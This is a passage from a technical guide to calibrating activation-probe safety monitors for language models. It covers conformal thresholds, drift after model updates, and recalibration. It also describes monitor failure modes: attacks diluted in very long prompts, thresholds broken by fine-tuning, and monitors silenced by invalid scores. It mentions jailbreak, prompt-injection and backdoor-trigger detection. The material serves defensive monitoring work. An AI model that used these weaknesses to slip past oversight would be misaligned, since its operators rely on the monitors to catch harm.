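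For yes-or-no losses, Bates and colleagues say that the exact binomial limit is the most precise and should always be used. With that limit, their method gives the same threshold as ranking the scores. Vovk (2012) shows in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that guarantees of this kind follow from classical statistics on tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a given share of a population with a given confidence.

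Simpler confidence limits can require far more data. The basic form of Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, so certifying a 1% budget takes almost 15,000 benign units even if none raises an alarm, compared with 299 for the exact limit. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a threshold procedure with a similar allowance. With 1,000 safe examples and 95% confidence, the procedure could certify only that the FPR was within 4.3 percentage points of the target.

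| Method | What stays within the budget | Minimum for 1% | Minimum for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentile | The rate on the calibration set | None | None |
| Conformal risk control | The average true rate over calibration sets | 99 | 999 |
| High-probability control, δ = 5% | The true rate for at least 95% of calibration sets | 299 | 2,995 |

An operator with one monitor should prefer high-probability control, because only the one threshold it sets affects its users. Conformal risk control makes more sense for a company that calibrates separate monitors for hundreds of customers and cares about the average across them.

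### Scores with few distinct values

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones in classifiers for unwanted email, using a 1% false-alarm budget and 2,000 legitimate emails for the conformal calibration. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 distinct answers when asked for the probability that each email was phishing. With an ordinary threshold, it flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of unwanted ones. The conformal threshold reduced these figures to 0.8% and 87.5%. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave the same results as the ordinary threshold, since neither can separate tied scores.

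The conformal correction can't explain such a large drop, because with 2,000 emails it allows 19 false alarms instead of 20. More likely, a large block of emails with tied scores raised alarms under the ordinary threshold, or the emails used to set that threshold differed from the test emails. For a fine-tuned BERT model with 1,176 distinct scores, the two thresholds gave FPRs of 0.8% and 0.6%.

A guarantee can also greatly reduce detection when scores are coarse. GPT-4o gave ten distinct scores, and its detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4% under the conformal threshold. That threshold flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails, because the next lower score would have exceeded the allowed false-alarm rate. Averaging three randomised runs gave finer scores and raised the detection rate to 73.2%. A linear probe's raw scores rarely have this problem, but an operator can create it by rounding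 them or by setting the threshold on the output of isotonic regression.

### Guarantees for a stream of scores

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer and colleagues applied both kinds of control to monitors that check a model's output as the model writes it. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety signal drops below a threshold, so a safe output counts as one false alarm if the signal drops below the threshold at any point. They tested this on two models' solutions to math problems, on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and on single exchanges from the FineHarm dataset.

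None of the signals came from activation probes. For mathematics, a separate model scored the correctness of each step. For the conversations, the signal was the probability that Llama Guard, a language model trained as a safety classifier, gave to "safe". For FineHarm, it came from a small model trained to detect harm token by token. The researchers also tried the probabilities that the answering model gave to its own tokens, which take almost no extra computation to obtain.

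They compared the simple threshold with *E-valuator* (2025), which uses a sequential test. After each step, the test estimates how many times more likely the signals so far would be for a bad output than for a good one. If the estimated ratio were exact, the chance that it would ever reach 20 on a good output would be at most 5%, so the monitor could raise an alarm at 20 and stay within a 5% budget. In practice the ratio has to be learned from data, and this version exceeded the 5% and 10% budgets for one of the mathematics models. A second version, which sets the cutoff on held-out good outputs, stayed within its budget.

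Both kinds of control also kept false alarms within their targets, and neither approach was consistently better at detection. On mathematics, the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions but raised their alarms much later than the simple thresholds, which raised theirs about halfway through the solution. The simple thresholds caught the most harm on FineHarm, while the second sequential test caught the most on the conversations.

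The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of method. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the classifier had been trained for exactly this task, but stayed below 80% on the conversations. On mathematics, with a false-alarm target of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when they used the separate model's scores, but only about half when they used token probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the signal limits how well a monitor can perform. The methods would work in the same way with a probe's scores, but these detection rates may not carry over.

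The same procedures can limit missed harm instead of false alarms if the operator calibrates on harmful cases. Certifying with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 10% of harmful cases takes at least 29 independent examples. These examples have to resemble future attacks, which is hard to ensure. When the researchers set a low target for missed errors on mathematics, the false-alarm rate was high.

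### An audit of four benchmarks

Gao tested ranked-score thresholds on real activation probes in four settings. The probes predicted whether a conversation was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey planted instructions (on the AgentDojo benchmark), and whether a web agent would fail its task (on ST-WebAgentBench). Gao certified thresholds at 95% confidence for budgets of 5% and 10%, and required a detection rate of at least 80% at both. The table shows the results for the probes alone.

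| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | FPR and TPR at the 5% budget | FPR and TPR at the 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the probes met the 80% requirement. A second AgentDojo probe, the one from the opening section, averaged activations over the whole request. It caught no unsafe cases at the 5% budget and 11% of them at the 10% budget.

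ST-WebAgentBench had 23 benign units, too few to certify a threshold at a 10% budget, which needs 29. The smallest budget that 23 units could certify is about 12%. Without a certified threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm. Its FPR was therefore zero, but Gao doesn't count that as a success.

The refusal benchmark had enough data to certify both thresholds. The main problem was that many refusals scored no higher than the highest-scoring requests that the model answered. Even a plain 5% threshold, with no allowance for sampling error, would have caught only 75% of refusals. The allowance made more of a difference at the 10% budget, where the plain threshold caught 81% of refusals but flagged 11.4% of the other requests.

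The high-stakes probe seems to have had both problems. With 69 benign units, the only threshold Gao could certify as keeping the FPR at or below 5% was the highest benign score, which should flag about 1.4% of new benign conversations on average. The 50% detection rate therefore corresponds to an FPR of about 1%, not 5%. With more benign data, Gao could have certified a lower threshold, which would probably have caught more high-stakes conversations.

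On AgentDojo, the calibration data didn't match the test data. The threshold for the 10% budget was the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores, with a certified false-alarm limit of 8.9%, yet it flagged 14 of the 75 benign test cases (19%). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. More calibration data from the same source would have made the limit more precise but no more accurate for the test cases.

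An operator can tell these problems apart with three checks. If the sample is smaller than the minimum, they need more benign units. If even a plain percentile threshold catches too little harm, they need a better probe or a second signal. If the monitor flags far more benign cases in new traffic than the Beta distribution predicts, they need calibration data that better matches deployment traffic.

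In the audit, activation probes improved detection when added to text-based monitors. On high-stakes conversations, adding the probe to a simple text classifier raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. On refusals, adding it to a stronger text-based monitor raised detection from 61% to 72%. Gao also retrained the refusal probe to rank well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory and used test data that Gao had already seen. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

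The tests were small. AgentDojo had only 75 benign test cases and too few unsafe ones to meet Gao's minimum. Both tests that Gao planned in advance used one layer of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo covered one type of attack, and ST-WebAgentBench covered one business application. The other two analyses were retrospective. Gao didn't choose the four settings at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often probes fail as alarms in general.

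### A false-alarm guarantee or a calibrated probability

A false-alarm guarantee describes benign sessions as a group, while a calibrated probability describes the sessions that receive a particular score. Conformal methods make it easy to confuse the two, because they can give each session a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of benign calibration scores at or above the session's score)/(n + 1).

In the running example, a session that scores 2.33 has a p-value of about 1%, because about 1% of benign sessions score at least as high. The actual chance that the session is harmful is about 0.04%, so reading the p-value as a 99% chance of harm would be base-rate neglect.

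Bista and colleagues warn against this reading but also assign actions by p-value, with automatic blocking at 0.5% or below. In the running example, that rule would block about 5,000 benign sessions a day to stop 92 harmful ones. The false-alarm guarantee would hold, but the rule would be bad unless blocking a benign session did very little damage. Blocking only sessions that are more likely harmful than not requires a threshold of 4.30, and certifying that threshold's FPR would take about 350,000 benign sessions.

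A false-alarm guarantee is the right choice when the operator wants to limit disruption to legitimate users. It needs no harmful examples and, unlike a calibrated probability, doesn't depend on the base rate. But it limits only the overall false-alarm rate, and the rate for some groups can be much higher. On AgentDojo, Gao's text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of benign cases overall and 14.3% of those involving the messaging application Slack.

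The operator needs a calibrated probability to choose between actions with different consequences, decide which alarms to review first, or combine the probe with other evidence. The operator can also certify a threshold that keeps false alarms within the budget, then use the probabilities to decide what to do with the sessions above it.

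## What breaks calibration after deployment

A fitted calibration map and a certified threshold stay the same until someone changes them, but the service around them keeps changing. New customers bring different work, developers update the model, and companies revise what they count as harm. Even a small mismatch between the calibration data and new cases can push a threshold over its budget. Gao's AgentDojo threshold went well over its budget on other cases from the same benchmark.

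### Four kinds of change

At a score s, the odds of harm are

π/(1 − π) × f₁(s)/f₀(s),

where π is the base rate and f₁ and f₀ are the densities of harmful and benign scores. New inputs, a new base rate, a new definition of harm and a changed model affect this formula in different ways.

New inputs change f₀, f₁ or both. Suppose the running example's service gains new legitimate uses, and benign scores rise by one unit. At the threshold of 3.15, false alarms rise from about 810 a day to about 15,700. The monitor still catches 80 of the 100 harmful sessions, but only 0.5% of its alarms are real, down from 9%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the day's errors total about 17,700 units of loss, compared with 10,000 without a monitor. The AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.983, so a team tracking only AUROC might not notice the change. The calibration map still gives a session that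 scores 4.30 a 50% chance of being harmful, although the true chance is now about 2%.

Label shift is a change in the base rate, π, that leaves the score distributions of harmful and harmless sessions the same. The base-rate correction can fix it. If harmful sessions rose from 100 to 1,000 a day, a session that scores 3.15 would have a 9% chance of being harmful instead of 1%.

When the definition of harm changes, some sessions move from one class to the other but their scores stay the same, so no statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal the change. If the operator banned the security testing in the earlier example, which accounts for 300 high-scoring benign sessions a day, the probability of harm at a score of 6 would rise from 25% to almost 100%.

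Changing the model changes its activations, and therefore the probe's scores, for the same text. This can affect f₀ and f₁ much as new inputs do, but the effect is easier to measure because the operator can run the same texts through both versions of the model.

### Longer inputs

A change in prompt length can make a threshold unreliable even when the subject stays the same. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes using only short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

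| Probe | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum (MultiMax), 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Attention within short windows, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The four probes perform similarly on short prompts, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

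The attention probe misses attacks in long prompts because its weights add up to one, so harmless text takes weight away from the attack. Suppose an attack has 50 tokens, each with a value of 5 and a weight 148 times that of an ordinary token, and that ordinary tokens have a value of −3. The attack gets 89% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, which scores 4.1, but only 0.8% in a 900,000-token prompt, which scores −2.9.

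Maximum pooling has the opposite problem, because longer texts tend to have higher maxima. The MultiMax probe scores every token with several different "heads" and adds up the highest score from each. If a threshold flagged 1% of benign 1,000-token texts, it would flag a prompt made up of 900 independent texts of this kind with probability 1 − 0.99^900, or 99.99%. Real prompts are repetitive, which probably explains why the measured rate was lower.

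More heads seem to make this worse, since each one can pick out a different odd token. A MultiMax probe without the extra heads flagged 7.8% of long benign prompts. But results for some probes of this type varied widely with the random starting point of training, so the exact effect of the heads is uncertain.

An operator could set a higher threshold for long prompts to offset the rise in the maximum. A lower threshold would not help much with dilution, because in the example above the long prompt with an attack scores less than 0.1 higher than one without. Training on long prompts worked, but it required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The windowed probe avoids most of that increase. It averages over only ten tokens at a time, so the length of the prompt can't dilute an attack.

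The number of turns in a conversation can also affect how often a probe flags benign inputs. A linear probe that pooled scores by taking the maximum of their moving average flagged 17% of benign single-turn security requests but 75% of benign multi-turn security conversations. Judging from the published percentages, there were only about 61 of these multi-turn conversations, but the difference is still too large to be due to chance.

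### Different kinds of traffic

Developers often calibrate on curated prompts because these prompts are easy to obtain and known to be benign. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether thresholds set this way work on real users' prompts. They trained linear probes on four open-weight chat models to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, which come from real chatbot users. The last two columns show the average share of attacks caught across twelve types of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

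| Monitored model | FPR on ToxicChat | FPR on WildChat | Attacks caught with the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught with a ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 77% | 40% |

A team that measured false alarms on Dolly would have reported that the probes detected 77 to 95% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate (FPR). At the same thresholds, the probes raised two to five times as many false alarms as planned on the real users' prompts in ToxicChat. Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat lowered the FPR there to 5% or less, but detection fell to between 40 and 71%.

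The Dolly sample had only 200 prompts, so sampling error alone could explain a true FPR of up to about 9%, but all eight measured rates are higher. Part of the gap may come from training, because Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 benign training prompts, and new prompts from a source used in training tend to get low scores. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either one, though still not perfectly.

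The same problem affects detectors that don't use activations. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by measuring how often the model accepts tokens proposed by a smaller draft model. This rate drops when a trigger is present, but even without one, it is lower for open-ended summaries than for structured tasks. The detector still distinguished triggered summaries from clean ones fairly well (AUROC 0.874), but summaries needed a different threshold. The paper recommends recalibrating on traffic from the intended deployment instead of training a new detector for each kind of text.

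Writing style had a similar effect on the thresholds of the medical probes described earlier.

Alfano and colleagues applied the Iris Cyber Probe to several kinds of benign data without changing its thresholds, which were set for a 5% budget on benign traces.

| Benign data | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All test traces | Trace | 5.44% |
| – from synthetic red-teaming | Trace | 2.48% |
| – from deployment | Trace | 6.93% |
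| – from the vendor Handshake | Trace | 9.64% |
| – from the vendor Gray Swan | Trace | 19.30% |
| SWE-chat, real users' coding sessions | Session | 0.56% |
| CyberSecEval, harmless security requests | Single request | 5.73% |

The overall rate of 5.44% is close to the target but depends on the mix of sources. A service whose traffic resembled the deployment traces would get nearly 40% more false alarms than planned. The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

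The 5.73% on security requests is also close to the target, though the two aren't directly comparable because each CyberSecEval case is a single request, not a whole trace. The probe flagged only 0.80% of chunks in wholly benign test traces, so it was about seven times as likely to flag a harmless security request as one of those chunks. It also caught fewer harmful requests, 78.7% compared with 94.7% in its own test set.

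### When the false positive rate is too low

Flagging only 0.56% of coding sessions is good for programmers, but it is a calibration failure because the operator was willing to accept more false alarms to catch more harm. If benign scores in the running example fell by one unit instead of rising, false alarms at the 3.15 threshold would drop from 810 a day to about 17, and the monitor would still catch 80 harmful sessions. Lowering the threshold to 2.15 would bring false alarms back to 810 and catch 97 harmful sessions.

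The probabilities would be wrong too. The map would give a session that scores 3.15 a 1% chance of being harmful, but the true chance would be 28%. Under the invented costs from the section on thresholds, the operator should pause such a session immediately, but the 1% estimate would fall on the border between running a second classifier and sending the session to ordinary human review.

The 3,217 SWE-chat sessions in the test were all benign, so they can't show how the probe scores harmful coding sessions and don't on their own justify lowering the threshold for coding sessions. If harmful coding sessions also score lower than other harmful sessions, the probe may be missing more of them than its test results suggest. An operator needs harmful examples from coding work to find out.

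### A new definition of harm

Changing the definition of harm can change the probabilities by a large factor. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 model outputs labelled harmful under the HarmBench benchmark and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. If the operator adopted the stricter standard, a monitor calibrated to the looser labels would overstate the risk for outputs like these by a factor of about 13, though this estimate is very rough because there were so few cases.

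A broader definition of harm can also damage the ranking. Suppose the operator bans a new activity that accounts for 100 sessions a day in the running example, and the probe, trained without examples of it labelled harmful, scores those sessions like ordinary benign ones. The AUROC would fall from 0.998 to 0.75 and the TPR from 80% to 40%, even though the probe's scores would not change. The probabilities for high scores would remain accurate, but a session that scores 0 would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about 3,000 times the probability the map assigns.

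A new calibration map could not fix this, so the operator would have to retrain the probe. The Iris probe learned one fixed cyber policy, but Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that follow a policy written at the time of use.

### Updates to the monitored model

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model. If an update changes a text's activations from x to x′, its score changes from s to

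s + w·(x′ − x).

If the added term is the same for every text, the ranking of scores stays the same. In the running example, adding one unit to every score would leave the AUROC at 0.998, but false alarms at the 3.15 threshold would rise to 15,700 a day and the map would overstate the odds of harm by a factor of 55. If the added term varies between texts, the ranking can change too.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how model updates affect ranking. The study used two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and linear probes for four properties: harmful requests, high stakes, personal information, and whether a request that sounds unsafe really is. Duan trained each probe on the original model, applied up to twelve updates to the model, and tested the unchanged probe on the same held-out prompts. The study covered 2,520 cases, using six layers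 and five training samples for each combination.

Some updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it uses fewer computing resources. The others fine-tuned the model with forms of LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. QLoRA trains the adapter on a quantized model.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
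|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little damage to probes because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, while fine-tuning can shift the internal representations. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC, so the information they rely on mostly survived the updates.

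The damage also varied with the property being probed. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes detecting personal information, but in only 8% for probes separating safe requests from unsafe ones. The updates included an adapter that retrained the model's refusal behaviour, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break a related probe.

Detection at a low FPR can fall sharply even when the AUROC barely changes. For the high-stakes probes, the median loss was 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in the detection rate at a 1% FPR. For the harmfulness probes, the median losses were 0.024 and 10 points. These medians include the quantized models, so the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger. But the detection figures are noisy, because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, and a 1% FPR allows only one false alarm among them.

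An operator can't tell from these results how far off an old threshold or calibration map would be, because a uniform shift in the scores would change neither AUROC nor detection at a given FPR. Duan recorded the probes' ECE but reports no values for the updated models. Quantization may therefore preserve the ranking but still move the scores enough to matter, so an operator should check the false alarm rate before keeping the old threshold. The percentages may also differ for other models, because thousands of cases from two models provide much less evidence than the same number from many models.

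### Batch size and numerical precision

A probe's score also depends slightly on how the server runs the model. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this changes a probe's verdict. The study ran three open-weight models at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in three number formats, using probes for two simple tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and detecting spam. The next table compares pairs of runs on the same inputs.

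| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the prompt, two runs with different batch sizes had read the same text, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. During generation, rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the text then differs from that point. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the two runs had diverged by the 20th token in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size did not affect any generated tokens or any of the 201,960 verdicts.

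These changes barely show up in average measures. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points and accuracy by an average of 0.31 points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. The overall false alarm rate may therefore stay on target even if the monitor interrupts a user on one attempt and not on the next. An operator who investigates alarms should save the original text and score, since rerunning the session may not reproduce them.

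If rounding changed scores in the running example by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 22 benign sessions a day would cross the 3.15 threshold, roughly half in each direction. That is a small number compared with 810 false alarms. The effect could be larger in practice, because production servers often use bigger batches than Khatri tested, and Khatri expects safety probes with low false-positive rates to be more sensitive than probes for sentiment or spam.

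One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely. The model's activations exceeded the largest number this 16-bit format can hold, and most of the recorded values became "not a number". In most programming languages, comparing such a value with a threshold returns false, so a monitor without a check for invalid scores would never raise an alarm. The model's own output was also invalid in these tests, so an operator would probably notice the failure quickly.

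### Signs of each change

The signs in the last column can overlap, and several changes can happen at once. A launch in a new industry, for example, may bring both new inputs and a new base rate.

| Change | Effect on ranking | Effect on probabilities | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of traffic | Often small, sometimes severe | Wrong by different amounts at different scores | The alarm rate changes, and new labels disagree with the map |
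| Longer inputs | Averages can lose short attacks | Too low with averages, too high with maxima | The alarm rate depends on length |
| New base rate | None | Odds wrong by the same factor everywhere | If harm rises, there are more alarms and a larger share are real |
| New definition of harm | Depends on how the probe scores the reclassified sessions | Wrong wherever sessions change class | Only in new labels, because the scores stay the same |
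| Quantized model | Usually small | Unknown until measured | The same texts get different scores on the old and new versions |
| Fine-tuned model | Often large | Unknown until measured, and may be large | The same texts get different scores, often in a different order |
| Batch size or number format | Almost none | Small random errors, larger if the generated text changes | Repeated runs give different verdicts near the threshold |

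## Detecting drift and recalibrating

The monitor already scores every session, so an operator can notice most changes without labels. Finding the cause usually takes some human review, and which repair will work depends on the cause.

### What to watch without labels

The simplest statistic is the share of sessions flagged. In the running example, the threshold of 3.15 flags about 890 sessions a day, with random variation of about 30. If benign scores rise by one unit, the daily count jumps to about 15,800, which an operator would notice within an hour.

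Score quantiles help locate the change. If the median rises along with the 99.9th percentile, scores have shifted across most of the traffic. If only the top quantiles rise, a small group of sessions is probably responsible. The operator should track quantiles separately by product, language and session length, because a change in one product can be hard to see in the combined data.

The mean and spread of the activations can reveal inputs unlike anything in the calibration set, even when their scores look ordinary. But a change in activations affects the score only if it has a component along the probe's weights, so a small change can matter more than a large one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, compared Llama-3-8B with its successor Llama-3.1-8B. A standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations was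 at least 0.99 at every layer (1 is a perfect match), but the false positive rate (FPR) of a probe with a fixed threshold more than tripled.

With a million sessions a day, the median score has a standard error of about 0.001, so a significance test would flag even a harmless shift of 0.01. It is better to set triggers by the size of the effect. In the running example, if all benign scores rose by 0.2, false alarms would roughly double.

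### More harm or more false alarms

Alarm counts can't show whether harm has increased. If the scores within each class stayed the same, alarms would rise from 890 to 15,800 only if harmful sessions rose from 100 to about 18,700 a day. An operator who believed this had happened would apply the base-rate correction, lowering the 1% cut from 3.15 to 1.84. If benign scores had instead risen by one unit, the monitor would then raise about 200,000 false alarms a day.

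In this case the median would reveal the mistake, because 18,700 extra harmful sessions would raise it by only about 0.02. But sometimes no statistic of the scores can help. The density of scores in live traffic is

π·f₁(s) + (1 − π)·f₀(s),

and different base rates and class distributions can produce exactly the same total. Suppose 300 extra sessions a day start to score like the example's harmful ones. They could be attacks or, as in the earlier example, companies testing their own defences. A session that scores 4.30 would have an 80% chance of being harmful in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. Reviewing ten random sessions that score above 5 would almost always settle the question.

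Shire and Kim measured the effect of ignoring this problem. After each model update, they moved the threshold so that the same fraction of unlabelled traffic scored above it. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the rule set the threshold too high. On one dataset, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the detection rate fell from around 40% to between 20% and 23%.

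### Triggers and a fallback threshold

The next table gives a possible maintenance schedule. The trigger levels are rough judgements, and an operator should adjust them to how much the service's traffic normally varies.

| What to check | When | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions flagged | Hourly | Double or half the usual rate for that hour and weekday | Review 20 random alarms |
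| Score quantiles in each product and length band | Daily | A move that would double or halve false alarms | Find the group that moved and label some of its sessions |
| Missing or invalid scores | Continuously | Any sustained rise | Treat the scores as unknown and fix the fault |
| Stored benign prompts | Before each model release | FPR at the current threshold doubles or halves | Set a new threshold before the release |
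| Randomly chosen labelled sessions | Weekly | Harm outside the range that the map predicts | Refit the map |

The labelled sessions should come from all traffic, with high-scoring sessions sampled more often and weights to correct for this. A random sample of 200 sessions a day helps find new kinds of benign use, but it would contain a harmful session only about once in 50 days.

The operator also needs a fallback threshold until the labels arrive. One option is to hold alarms at their usual level of 890 a day. If benign scores had risen, this limit would put the threshold at 4.14 and catch 44 harmful sessions, almost as many as full recalibration would. But if the extra alarms came from 18,700 harmful sessions, the same limit would raise the threshold to 5.67 and catch under 5% of them. The operator should therefore review 20 random alarms first. About 19 would be harmful in a wave of attacks,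 and probably none if benign scores had risen. In the meantime, the operator can use the stricter threshold for blocking and the old one for logging and automated checks.

### Testing each new model version

Stored benign prompts separate a change in the model, which alters their scores, from a change in the traffic, which doesn't.

Shire and Kim tested this approach on 16 updates between public language models. They trained probes for harmful prompts on the older model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the newer model. In 11 of the 18 main tests, the FPR at least doubled or halved, although no AUROC changed by more than 0.006. In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. Another update cut the FPR to about a twentieth of its original value and detection from 74% to 37%. Eight of these 11 shifts came from the nine tests in the first part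 of the study, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. The second part mostly compared successive chat models, but it also used a different prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

They also compared ways to detect these failures. One check estimates the FPR from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the stored benign scores. For a threshold T, it calculates

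[1 − Φ((T − μ_new)/σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_old)/σ_old)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and raises a warning if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the running example, a one-unit rise in benign scores gives a ratio of about 19. The table shows the results for 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer.

| Check | Failed thresholds detected | Sound thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
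| Large fall in AUROC, or an AUROC below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Ratio estimated from the mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The direct count is about as good as the estimate and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it is the natural default. At very small FPRs, too few stored prompts exceed the threshold for the count to be useful, and the estimate may be the only option.

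The cheapest repair after an update is to set a new threshold on the stored prompts' new scores. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target in all nine tests in the first part of the study. That average covers many random splits of the data, however, and a single threshold set on 1,000 cases can be much further off, as it can when the operator first sets one. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of benign cases needed to estimate an FPR of p to within a relative error of r:

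n ≈ 4/(r²p).

Keeping the error to 25% takes 6,400 prompts at an FPR of 1% and 64,000 at an FPR of 0.1%.

Berlin proposes refitting the whole scale at each release so that a rescaled score of 0.5 corresponds to an FPR of 0.1% and a score of 0.7 to an FPR of 0.01%. Other software can then keep its thresholds when the model changes. In a test on credit card transactions, the measured FPR was 0.0093% (95% interval 0.005% to 0.016%) against a target of 0.01%. This shows that the scale can be accurate for one release, but the test used a single detector and so did not measure how well the method works over a series of releases.

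Stored prompts are useful only while they resemble the service's benign traffic. If the operator sets a new threshold on curated instructions, it could have the same problem as the Dolly thresholds in the previous section. A new threshold also restores only the FPR, so the operator still needs to check the probabilities and the detection rate.

### Changing the offset or refitting the map

The simplest way to correct the probabilities is to change the map's offset, which adds the same amount to every logit. This exactly corrects for a change in the base rate, or for a model update that adds a constant to every score. Refitting the slope as well, as in ordinary Platt scaling, can correct scores that have become too spread out or too compressed, but it assumes that the log-odds of harm are still linear in the score.

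When benign scores rise by one unit in the running example, the class means become 1 and 4, and the correct log-odds in deployment change from 4s − 17.21 to 3s − 16.71. The table compares the repairs, assuming unlimited labels and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Map | Score at the 1% cut | False alarms a day | Harmful sessions caught | Total loss | True probability where the map gives 50% |
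|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3.15 | 810 | 80 | 2,800 | 50% |
| Old map after the change | 3.15 | 15,700 | 80 | 17,700 | 2% |
| New offset only | 4.05 | 1,100 | 48 | 6,300 | 25% |
| New slope and offset | 4.04 | 1,200 | 49 | 6,300 | 50% |

Recalibration cuts the loss by almost two-thirds and makes the probabilities accurate again, but the monitor now catches 49 harmful sessions instead of 80. The benign and harmful scores overlap more than before, and no calibration map can reduce that overlap. The operator could accept more false alarms to catch more harm, but that would increase the total loss, given how it weights misses and false alarms. Detecting more harm at the same false-alarm rate requires a better probe or a second signal.

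Changing only the offset works just as well here for an operator with a single threshold at 1%. It would be a poor choice for an operator who also blocks sessions above 50%, because a session assigned a probability of 50% would have only a 25% chance of being harmful.

### How many new labels a repair needs

Published estimates of how many labels recalibration needs are often low because the events being detected are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends 50 to 200 labelled examples to estimate a new base rate and correct the offset. The new base rate in its example is 35%. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) needed only eight labels to correct the threshold of a probe that judges whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. With the old threshold, the probe classified 99% of cases as ready, although only 13 to 29% were. The AUROC was unchanged,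 at 0.65 to 0.76.

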